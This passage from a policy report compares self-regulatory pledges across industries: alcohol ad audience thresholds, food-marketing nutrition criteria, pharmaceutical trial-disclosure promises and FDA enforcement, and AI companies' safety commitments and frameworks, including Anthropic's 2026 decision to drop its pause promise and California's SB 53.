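Spirits' share of beer and spirits adverts on cable rose from under 2% in 2001 to 31% in 2004. Brewers also more than doubled their own adverts, possibly to defend their market share, although advertisers of all kinds were moving to cable in those years.

The big networks relented about a decade after NBC's attempt. CBS and ABC began accepting liquor adverts late at night, and in spring 2012 NBC took them after 11pm if at least 90% of the audience was old enough to drink (Schultz, *Hard Time*, 2012). By then cable channels had carried thousands of liquor adverts without provoking a ban on beer advertising, so the risk probably looked smaller. In 2017 the National Football League let broadcasters show up to four spirits adverts a game (Fox Business, *NFL Adds Liquor to Menu of Ads*). In 2023 Crown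 Royal, the whisky from the Corpus Christi commercial, advertised at the Super Bowl after the brewer Anheuser-Busch gave up its exclusive rights (Fox Sports, *Here's why this year's Super Bowl beer ads go beyond Bud*).

Ending the pledge therefore changed what distillers did, but it is much less certain that it led more young people to drink. CAMY later estimated that the average young person saw 366 alcohol adverts on television in 2009, up from 217 in 2001. According to Next TV's *CAMY*, spirits adverts on cable drove the increase, and the distillers called the study careless or biased. CAMY also cites research linking such adverts to young people's drinking and their intentions to drink. But the FTC noted in 2003 that teenage drinking had continued to fall while companies heavily marketed sweet, flavoured malt drinks. Drinking might have fallen faster without that marketing, though.

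### How many young viewers are too many?

While spirits adverts were spreading, the alcohol industry tightened its rules on audience age in 2003. Until then, companies could advertise wherever at least half the audience was 21 or older, the American drinking age. This was lax, because only about 30% of Americans were under 21. Hardly any programme outside children's television would have failed the test.

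The FTC reported in September 2003 that the old standard let adverts reach "a substantial youth audience". That month the brewers' and distillers' associations raised the minimum share of adults in the audience to 70%. CAMY attributes the change to growing criticism. The distillers also had a commercial reason to look responsible, because they still wanted to advertise on the networks. A year earlier the president of DISCUS, the distillers' association, had offered to discuss common standards with brewers and winemakers to get adverts for all alcoholic drinks on air.

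The distillers' minimum has since risen to 71.6% and then 73.8%, the figure reported in Advertising Law Updates' *DISCUS Raises Adult Demographic Placement Standard to 73.8%*. These numbers match the share of Americans aged 21 or over in the 2010 and 2020 censuses. A fixed threshold becomes easier to meet as the population ages, so the latest increase mostly stopped the rule from getting weaker. If DISCUS had kept 71.6%, companies could have advertised to audiences in which 28.4% were under 21, although under-21s made up only 26.2% of the population.

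Critics object that the standard counts small children together with teenagers. A programme that no small children watch could pass with an audience that is 25% teenagers, even though people aged 12 to 20 are only about 15% of the population aged 12 and over. *Striking a Balance* examined how companies could rearrange their advertising to meet a 15% cap instead.

Companies have mostly complied with the standard they chose. The FTC's *Self-Regulation in the Alcohol Industry* (2008) examined compliance with the 70% rule using data the FTC had ordered companies to provide. In the first half of 2006, 92% of adverts met the standard, according to Next TV's *FTC Report Gives Alcohol Advertisers Good Grade*. These adverts accounted for 97% of "impressions" (individual viewings of an advert), because the adverts that failed tended to have small audiences. The FTC's next report, in 2014, examined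 14 large companies and found that more than 97% of impressions and 99.5% of online adverts complied, according to DISCUS.

CAMY's figures for cable look worse than the FTC's. The share of alcohol adverts with audiences more than 30% underage fell from 16.3% in 2001 to 13.4% in 2004, but the number of these adverts nearly doubled, from 9,235 to 18,027, because companies were advertising so much more. A company can therefore follow a stricter rule more closely and still reach more children if it buys enough adverts. These results are compatible with the FTC's, since CAMY counted adverts on cable soon after the rule changed, while the FTC looked at several media two years later.

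### Food companies rewrite their nutrition rules

In 2006 ten large American food companies, including Coca-Cola, Kellogg and McDonald's, launched the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative under the Council of Better Business Bureaus. They agreed that at least half of their advertising to children under 12 would promote healthier products or habits, and later raised the share to all of it. At first each company decided what counted as healthier. In a 2009 evaluation, Kunkel and colleagues found that more than two thirds of the participating companies' adverts to children were still for foods in the poorest of three nutritional categories.

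Then, in April 2011, four federal agencies proposed voluntary nutrition guidelines for food advertised to children. Companies feared that these would become the benchmark for everyone. That July the initiative announced common criteria of its own, to take effect at the end of 2013. Its members would have to change about a third of the products they were advertising to children or stop advertising them. Kellogg's own rules, for instance, had allowed 12 grams of sugar in a serving of cereal, while the common limit was 10 grams.

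Congress soon required the agencies to show that the benefits of their guidelines would outweigh the costs, and the agencies never finished the guidelines. The industry's criteria stayed in place and were less strict than the government's proposal, as Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model would predict. In 2015, Schermbeck and Powell compared the initiative's list of approved products, which companies could advertise to children under the pledge, with the agencies' proposed limits on fat, sugar and salt. They found that 53% of the products did not meet the limits.

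## What happened to drug companies' promises to publish clinical trials?

Like the food companies, drug companies wrote their own pledges while legislators were considering stricter rules. They promised to make the results of their clinical trials public, and by 2016 nearly all of the largest had a policy to do so. The main studies of these policies describe hardly any companies openly retracting one. But many policies were so loosely worded that a company could withhold results without violating its policy.

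### What a company can disclose about a trial

The least a company can do is register a trial by entering a few details, such as the treatment and the kind of patients, in a public database. It can then publish summary results, either in a journal article or as tables in the database. Companies also write clinical study reports for regulators, which can run to thousands of pages. *Pharmaceutical companies’ policies on access to trial data, results, and methods* (Goldacre, Lane and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that these reports contain twice as much information on benefits and harms as journal articles do. Patient-level data, the raw records of each participant, let outsiders check the company's analysis. Because these records could identify participants, companies generally give researchers controlled access rather than posting them publicly.

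Doctors overestimate a drug's benefit when disappointing trials go unpublished. Suppose a company runs four equally large trials of an antidepressant. In two, the recovery rate is 10 percentage points higher on the drug than on a placebo, and in the other two there is no difference. The average benefit is 5 points, but a doctor who can read only the two successful trials will think it is 10.

Missing trials can also hide harm. Sim and Detmer (2005), in *Beyond Trial Registration*, recount that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) settled a $2.5 million lawsuit in 2004 over suppressed results, which showed that its antidepressant Paxil increased suicidal thoughts in children. Critics also accused Merck and Pfizer of withholding evidence that a class of painkillers, including Merck's Vioxx, raised the risk of heart disease. Vioxx came off the market. Registration alone would not have revealed these dangers,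 but researchers can learn from it that a trial exists and ask what happened to it.

### The industry's promises

According to MDedge, members of Congress introduced bills in October 2004 that would have made companies register every trial or face penalties of up to $10,000 a day, but the bills did not pass. The next year, drug companies' associations in the United States, Europe and Japan and their international federation issued joint principles on registering trials and sharing summary results. This sequence fits Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model of how industries forestall laws. But medical journals had also just announced that they would stop publishing unregistered trials, which gave companies a second reason to act.

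In 2013 the American and European associations, PhRMA and EFPIA, went further with new principles under which companies would set up a process by 2014 for researchers to apply for study reports and patient-level data. When Goldacre and colleagues asked whether the earlier principles bound members, the associations replied that the principles were "voluntary" but that their boards encouraged companies to follow them.

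Companies differed greatly in how much they were willing to disclose. GSK backed AllTrials, a campaign to have every trial published, promised to share study reports for all its trials back to 2000, and set up a unit to do the work. In the same year, AbbVie and InterMune sued the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to stop it from releasing the same kind of report.

### What the policies covered

Goldacre and colleagues read 527 pages of policy documents from 42 drug companies, as they stood on 17 April 2016. At least three researchers coded each policy separately and then agreed on a result. The sample included 23 of the 25 largest companies by revenue, and the figures below are for those 23.

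| What the policy promised | Companies out of 23 |
|---|---|
| Register all new trials | 21 |
| Make all summary results available | 22 |
| Post summary results on the American registry within 12 months | 9 |
| Include summary results for unlicensed products | 6 |
| Share study reports in some form | 21 |
| Include study reports for unlicensed products | 2 |
| Share patient-level data on request | 22 |
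| Include patient-level data for unlicensed products | 1 |
| Check the company's own compliance with its registration policy | 2 |

Nearly all the companies made the broad promises, but few set a deadline or covered unlicensed products. The researchers point out that without a deadline, a company that never published its results would still not have breached its policy. Even GSK, the only company whose patient-data policy covered unlicensed products, had not committed to posting summary results within 12 months. The 19 smaller companies promised less than the larger ones.

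Some of the companies' commitments hardly amounted to promises. Merck Serono's was that its trials in patients "will be considered for publication", and Purdue promised to publish the results of "many" of its trials. AbbVie said it would submit each trial to a journal "within 12 months, and no later than 18 months". Daiichi Sankyo's entire policy was one sentence about following local regulations. Lundbeck said it followed the Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of medical ethics that requires all results to be public, but it also listed trials whose results it would not report.

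Other conditions were clear but excluded the trials that doctors might most want to see. Several companies would release study reports only after both Europe and the United States had approved the drug. This excluded any drug that only one of them approved, such as the antidepressant reboxetine. When regulators disagree, a drug's benefits and risks are probably closely balanced, so outside researchers have more reason to check the evidence.

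One of the researchers, Síle Lane, coordinated the AllTrials campaign, so the team had a view on what companies ought to promise. But the team published its data and sent each company its results so it could dispute them. The 23 companies that replied raised over 300 objections, and the team changed seven of 1,806 coded items in response.

Eleven companies said they did more than their policies promised. Novo Nordisk said it considered all requests for data, including those outside its stated limits, but did not publicize this because it did not want to encourage such requests. A vague policy therefore doesn't prove that a company hides its results, but outsiders can't hold the company to its better practice, which it could end without revising the policy.

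### Failing to deliver without changing the policy

Goldacre and colleagues looked at companies' policies on a single day, so they would have missed most earlier revisions. They did find two pledges that companies had left in place after the means of keeping them had disappeared. AstraZeneca was still promising to post information on an industry website that had not existed since 2011. AbbVie said that it had moved the same website's contents to its own site, but every results link the researchers tried led to an error page. These cases resemble the lapsed emissions targets, except that the promises were still online.

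A drug company has little reason to withdraw a pledge to publish trial results. If the pledge has no deadline, the company can avoid the cost of preparing results without changing the pledge. Withdrawing it would save no more money and would attract attention.

Companies have also been uneven in keeping their promise to share data. *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing*, a review of the 2013 principles, recommends clearer rules on what companies should share, when and on what conditions. It notes that most of its recommendations are already in use, but "in a fragmented manner across companies". Goldacre and colleagues had found a similar pattern in companies' promises. For each standard they tested, except submitting all trials to a journal within a year, at least one company had already promised to meet it. The standards were therefore realistic, but most companies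 had chosen not to adopt them all.

### The journals' deadline

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include *The New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would consider a trial for publication only if its sponsor had entered it in a public register. Sponsors had to register trials starting in July 2005 or later before the first patient enrolled. They had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way.

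*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) examined the American register before and after the 13 September deadline. Between 20 May and 11 October the number of registered studies rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714, with most of the increase in the weeks around the deadline. The number of companies registering trials rose from 328 to 575, and the 575 included the 20 largest drug companies by American sales.

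The Vioxx scandal and the industry's new principles might also have encouraged companies to register trials, but neither explains why registrations peaked that month. Registrations in Japan also peaked then, and *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* likewise attributes that peak mainly to the journals.

Companies also registered many trials that an existing American law did not cover. That law required them to register trials for serious or life-threatening conditions, but only if they were testing the treatment under a special FDA application for investigational drugs. Trials outside that application made up 4% of company trials in May and 45% of those that companies added by October.

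Universities, foundations and similar sponsors reacted even more strongly, though they started from a much lower base. Their registered trials of treatments rose from 273 to 4,825, while companies' rose from 2,064 to 4,734. Academics probably had the most to fear from the rule, because their careers depend on publishing in journals.

Companies registered trials more readily than they provided details about them. In May, 91% of Merck's drug trials on the register had only a vague description, such as "investigational drug", instead of the treatment's name. By October, fewer than 1% did. But the American register did not require companies to state a trial's main outcome, and they left that field blank in 24% of their new entries. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials, but Novartis did so for only 8 of 239. A company that has not named a main outcome in advance can later choose whichever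 one makes the drug look best.

Editors did not enforce their rule perfectly either. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28% of the trials published in ten leading journals were unregistered. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* found that sponsors had substantively changed the main outcome between registration and publication in 17% of the registered trials it examined from the committee's own journals. Editors could have spotted these changes by comparing the article with the register, but that takes more work than asking for a registration number.

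### A law with unused fines

In 2007, Congress passed a law requiring sponsors of certain trials to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register, within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The government didn't publish the detailed rules until late 2016, and the first results under them were due in January 2018. The FDA can fine sponsors who don't comply more than $10,000 a day.

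DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked every trial whose results they could identify as due by September 2019. Of 4,209 trials, sponsors had reported 1,722 (41%) on time and 964 late. The remaining 1,523 (36%) had no results on the register. The share reported on time stopped rising in July 2018. The team left out trials whose legal status was unclear. They did not look for results published elsewhere, so some of the missing results may have appeared in journals.

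After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of non-commercial sponsors outside government, such as universities. The US government had the worst record, with 31% of its trials reported on time. Companies' pledges may have contributed to their lead, but companies also employ regulatory specialists and need the FDA's approval for their next drug. Overdue company trials, however, were more likely than other sponsors' overdue trials to stay unreported. That would fit a mixture of companies that report promptly and others that have decided not to report, although the data can't show motives.

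The FDA has responded mostly with warnings. By April 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021 (FDA Law Blog, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). In October it sent two more formal notices, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). It has never imposed a fine, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026). When the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned for fines, the FDA refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary notices (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

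A rough calculation shows how weak this deterrent is. A fine of $10,000 a day for a year would come to $3.65 million. But if 3,000 overdue trials have led to no fines, the chance of a fine for any one trial is very probably below 0.1%, which makes the expected penalty less than $3,650. That could easily be less than the cost of preparing the results. The real figure is probably even lower, because the FDA first sends a preliminary notice and then a formal one, after which the sponsor has 30 days to comply (FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*). A sponsor that is years late will probably never receive a notice, and if it does, it can still avoid a fine by complying in time.

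The law is hard to enforce. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, blames the way Congress wrote it, since FDA staff have to study each trial's file to determine whether the law applies. In March 2026 the agency tried an easier approach and emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register. Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results".

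TranspariMED had suggested such emails and expects them to prompt sponsors to report hundreds of missing results. Christopher Morten, a law professor who was behind the petition for fines, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive". Nobody has yet published data on how the recipients responded. TranspariMED plans to request the FDA's list, check each trial and name the sponsors that still haven't reported.

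The delays also affect approved drugs. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024, and found that results took longer to post, on average, than the one-year limit allows.

### Do public trackers help?

*Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public website run by the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford, lists each overdue American trial with its sponsor and the number of days it is late. It also adds up the fines that the government could have imposed. This makes it much easier to catch sponsors that haven't reported their results on time.

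The evidence that tracking changes behaviour is mixed. The American tracker was already running in 2018, when the share of trials reported on time stopped rising. TranspariMED reports that an independent tool now shows 21.5% of due results as missing, compared with 36% in DeVito and colleagues' 2019 count. This suggests that reporting has improved without fines, but part of the drop may have come only because sponsors have had several more years to report late. In 2019, no trial under the new rules was even two years overdue.

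The European record is more encouraging. Kelland (2018) reported that almost half of the trials on the EU's register had breached its reporting rule, although most large drug companies were close to complying. The researchers also launched a tracker. Among 49 major non-commercial sponsors, the number that had reported nothing fell from 27 in 2018 to 10 in 2021. By then, 13 had reached a reporting rate of at least 90%, which none had done before.

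The tracker can't explain all of this, because it covered every country and the results varied widely between them. By 2021 non-commercial sponsors in Britain had reported results for 94% of their due trials, while the rates in Spain, France and the Netherlands ranged from 4% to 21%. Pressure within each country is the likelier reason. National regulators in six European countries have contacted sponsors directly, which TranspariMED called "remarkably successful", according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*. A tracker shows regulators which sponsors to contact, and it is probably most useful where someone with authority acts on it.

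Europe then moved to a new register with a firmer legal duty to report results, but sponsors again failed to report many of them. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes a study he led of the first 234 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late, while the other 98 (42%) had no substantive results. The team also found 47 documents presented as results that left out the main outcomes, the number of participants or both.

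After 20 health groups complained, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) promised in July 2026 to improve its reminders and monitoring (EMA, *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network*, 2026). *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that the agency now publishes regular figures, and that the latest show results missing for fewer than 10% of the trials due to report them.

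The fall from 42% to under 10% is probably smaller than it looks. Bruckner notes that regulators don't appear to check what the uploaded documents contain. If each of the 47 inadequate documents belonged to a different one of the 98 trials, a simple count of uploads would have put the earlier missing share at 51 out of 234, or 22%, instead of 42%. Some sponsors also have extensions that only regulators can see. Still, the agency chose to publish the share of results that are missing as well as the number posted, so outsiders can see whether the rate gets worse.

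### Why the journals were faster

The journals' registration rule changed sponsors' behaviour within a year of being announced. The American law took a decade to come into full effect, and a large minority of sponsors then ignored it. Editors could reject a paper without proving anything in court, and they only had to ask for a registration number. The FDA has to establish that the law covers a trial, send two notices and then decide whether a fine is worth pursuing.

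The timing of the rule also helped, because a sponsor had to register a new trial before enrolling patients, when it did not yet know the result. Suppose registering a trial costs $2,000, publishing a success would be worth $1 million to the company, and the trial has a 50% chance of success. Registering protects an expected $500,000, so it is clearly worthwhile. If the trial then fails, the company may not want to publish it, but the trial is already on the public record.

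Journals would find it much harder to force the company to release the results of that failed trial, because it has no article to submit and an editor has nothing to refuse. Journals could demand patient-level data for the successful trials, but releasing that data costs far more than registration, since the company has to protect participants' privacy and may help competitors or expose errors in its own analysis. If preparing and releasing the data would cost $1.5 million, the company would do better to give up an article worth $1 million or submit it to a less demanding journal.

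Drug regulators have more power over companies, because companies need their approval to sell a medicine and submit study reports to get it. The EMA began releasing these reports on request in 2010, after the European ombudsman ruled that withholding them was maladministration, and it now publishes clinical data from companies' applications on its website. This publication doesn't depend on companies keeping their pledges, but it leaves out drugs that companies abandon before applying for approval. Funders can push for some of those trials to be reported. According to Bruckner's group, a French ministry cuts funding to researchers who fail to register and report their trials, but this doesn't affect companies that pay for their own research.

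## What have AI companies done with their safety pledges?

Unlike a drug company selling a new medicine, an AI company in most countries can release a new model without a regulator's approval. The early limits on what AI companies built and released therefore came mainly from their own promises. Several of the largest companies have since weakened those promises. California now requires big AI developers to publish and follow safety rules, but lets them choose the rules.

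In 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Apple signed in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers such as helping people make biological weapons, and protecting the models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run a copy of the model.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since published their own.

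### Did companies do what they told the White House?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every test, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

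Companies passed 53% of the tests on average. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The researchers also give an average of 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits their scores for individual companies.) A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of protection, so a company that scored zero may still protect its weights. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to withhold details of their defences that could help thieves.

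High scores can mislead too. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but eight of them passed automatically because they don't make models that produce either. Every company passed on reporting what its models can do, but companies would want to tell customers that anyway.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. The scores measure how closely companies' published conduct matched the commitments, but not whether the commitments changed that conduct. To make this effect easier to judge, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report six months after signing on what they have done.

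### Frameworks that changed between versions

A safety framework should be easier to check than a promise to the White House, because the company writes down its own thresholds and responses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising because those industries have had decades to develop their rules, but a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. As with drug companies' policies on trial data, most AI companies had promised much less than others in their industry had shown to be possible.

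During the study, xAI and Google DeepMind both published new versions of their frameworks. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside specialists test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some emergencies to "we may notify".

Google DeepMind made the thresholds in its safety framework vaguer. The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but in version 3.0 it refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". The new version also replaces the three named councils that oversaw the framework with an "appropriate governance function", and it lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether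 to release it. Google DeepMind presented the new version as stronger, and it did add a category for AI that manipulates people.

Stelling and colleagues warn that a changed text does not necessarily mean changed practice, since a company can tighten its internal procedures while simplifying what it publishes. Google DeepMind's three councils, for example, may well still meet. But xAI's change from "would" to "may" weakens its pledge even if it still uses outside testers, because it can now stop without breaking its word. Neither company published a log explaining its changes, so outsiders could not tell whether they were sensible corrections or retreats.

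Google had revised a broader pledge earlier that year. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, it listed uses of AI that it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the list in February 2025. In a post about the revised principles, two executives stressed global competition and the need for democracies to lead in AI.

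| Company | What changed | How the company made it known |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | Removed its list of uses it would not pursue | Note added to a 2018 blog post, with a new post on its principles |
| xAI, August 2025 | Dropped its commitment to outside testing of safeguards | New version without an explanation |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Made thresholds vaguer and allowed comparisons with competitors' risks | New version without a clear explanation of these changes |
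| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped its promise to pause | New version with a long public explanation |

Google left its original 2018 post online, so anyone could compare the old and new principles. Readers had to compare the old and new versions of the xAI and Google DeepMind frameworks line by line to find the changes. Anthropic gave up the most important promise of the four, but was also the most open about it.

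### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed the protections required for each level of dangerous capability. If a model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready, Anthropic would pause the model's development and release. The company described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

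On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the previous version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with version 3.0. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund compare the two versions for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections not ready in time | Pause development and release | No promise to pause |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Anthropic's own commitment at a higher capability level | Recommendation for the whole industry |
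| AI that automates AI research | From the point where a model could replace an entry-level researcher, make a case that risks are acceptable | From the point where a model could fit two years of progress into one, pursue the goals in a published roadmap |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required |

Anthropic therefore did not remove any protection it already had. It withdrew promises about stronger ones that it would have needed later.

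Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. The original policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If Anthropic used this exception, it would have had to invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was binding. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them. Widening the exception was already a retreat from the promise, though a less visible one than in 2026.

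Anthropic replaced its earlier promise with two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, safeguards and research that the company considers "ambitious but achievable". Anthropic says that missing these goals would reflect poorly on it, but they are not hard commitments. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months to assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it went ahead with them. Models can cause harm before their release, and the reports cover those that only staff can use, if Anthropic decides that they pose significant extra risks.

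The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report if Anthropic decides to proceed partly because its model adds little to the risk from other developers. An independent reviewer has to examine a report only if it covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed significant parts of the text. Anthropic also promised to make a serious effort to match any competitor's better protections if it can do so at a similar cost.

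### The argument over the change

Anthropic's main argument was that one company's restraint achieves little if the others carry on, a problem a soy trader acting alone would also have had. Anthropic argued that it would fall behind less careful developers and lose its ability to do useful safety research. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

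Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, had pushed for the change for about a year and was enthusiastic about the result. He thinks the old policy distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to stop work for a long time, so staff were under great pressure to conclude that it had not. He does not think they made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself.

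A promise to pause can give a company a reason to understate its model's abilities. Suppose, for example, that a pause would cost the company $5 billion and being caught understating the abilities would cost it $20 billion. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, understating them has an expected cost of $2 billion, which is $3 billion less than pausing. Without the promise, the company has much less reason to mislead anyone, but the public then gets an honest warning about a dangerous model instead of a pause.

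Karnofsky also argues that the old goals were out of reach. The higher levels implied protecting model weights against the best-funded government hackers, and the think tank RAND had concluded that nobody can currently achieve the strongest form of this security. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. In the earlier model, S, the saving from dropping the pledge, was therefore about to jump. The promise to pause had barely constrained Anthropic in 2023, when no model was close to those thresholds, and the company withdrew it just as it was becoming a serious constraint. Critics can fairly reply that such a promise is only useful once it constrains the company that made it.

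Williams and Freund also worry that a Risk Report wouldn't alert governments the way a pause would. Governments would probably take notice if a leading company stopped work because its own model was too dangerous. Karnofsky expects a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. A company that paused then might only look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He hasn't ruled out a pause, but he doesn't want to commit to one in advance.

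Some evidence suggests that the old policy changed what Anthropic did. Karnofsky credits it with the company's defences against "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) by users seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. These defences needed work from many departments with other priorities, and a public commitment helped to get it done. Karnofsky works for Anthropic, but he also criticises the policy, which he thinks may have drawn effort away from more routine security work and towards protecting model weights. He concludes from this that companies respond best to goals they can reach.

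Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new version at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and actually pause, which they thought unlikely. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could admit that it would probably not pause and offer more information instead. They prefer the third, because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow.

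That is a good argument against keeping the old promise unchanged, but it doesn't justify everything Anthropic removed. Williams and Freund themselves suggest Anthropic could have promised minimum spending or staffing for the goals in its roadmap, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability. It could have kept either promise regardless of what its competitors did. Karnofsky's point about distorted judgement is also some reason to let outsiders decide when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says there are not yet enough established organisations to do this work. Williams and Freund reply that it could help create them by committing to use them.

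They also think Anthropic has campaigned less for regulation than its own reasoning implies it should. If no company can safely slow down alone, only a rule that applies to all of them will work.

### Grades, rivals and the missing penalty

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything in return. By July 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or eliminated promises to pause if their systems reached specified danger thresholds, according to reviewers for the AI Safety Index. The index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, and Axios reported the findings in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Google DeepMind had loosened its framework months before Anthropic's change, so the findings don't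 show that the others copied Anthropic.

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers accused companies of "moving the goalposts" on their promises to pause. Axios points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, inspect and adapt. These objections apply more to the grades than to the finding about pauses, which is based on what companies had written.

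The index also noted that companies that once broadly prohibited military work now do it. Google's abandoned list is the clearest example of a written pledge that had restricted such work.

Anthropic lost some trust. Williams and Freund report complaints that it had made its promise seem firmer than it was, and that people may now doubt its new commitments too. Measurable harm to the company is much harder to identify. Anthropic still ranked first in the index five months after it dropped the promise, and its main American rivals had weakened their own promises, which left few alternatives for a customer who wanted to leave in protest. British diners had the same difficulty when restaurant chains dropped their chicken pledge together.

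Scorecards may still have some influence. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, though hardly any had been interested at first. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said the survey was affecting discussions inside companies, but he has an obvious stake in believing that.

### California's law

California has made it riskier for AI companies to ignore their own safety promises. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain how they will prevent catastrophes, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must not make misleading statements about whether they comply.

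The law still lets a developer weaken its framework, but if the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would have addressed the main complaint about xAI and Google DeepMind, that readers had to find the changes and guess the reasons. In the earlier model, the law raises p, the chance that someone notices a retreat.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind California's approach. Companies know the technology best, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and collects evidence that public bodies can use to check them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, developers must also report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, and employees who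 report dangers get legal protection.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. A large company could easily afford that, though a finding that it had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine by damaging its reputation.

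The law also gives companies a reason to promise little, since they can break only the rules they have written. Some now keep their legal promises separate from their voluntary ones. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the California law, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. A company may be able to weaken a voluntary policy without giving the justification the law requires if the policy is not part of the framework the law covers.

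### The allegations against OpenAI

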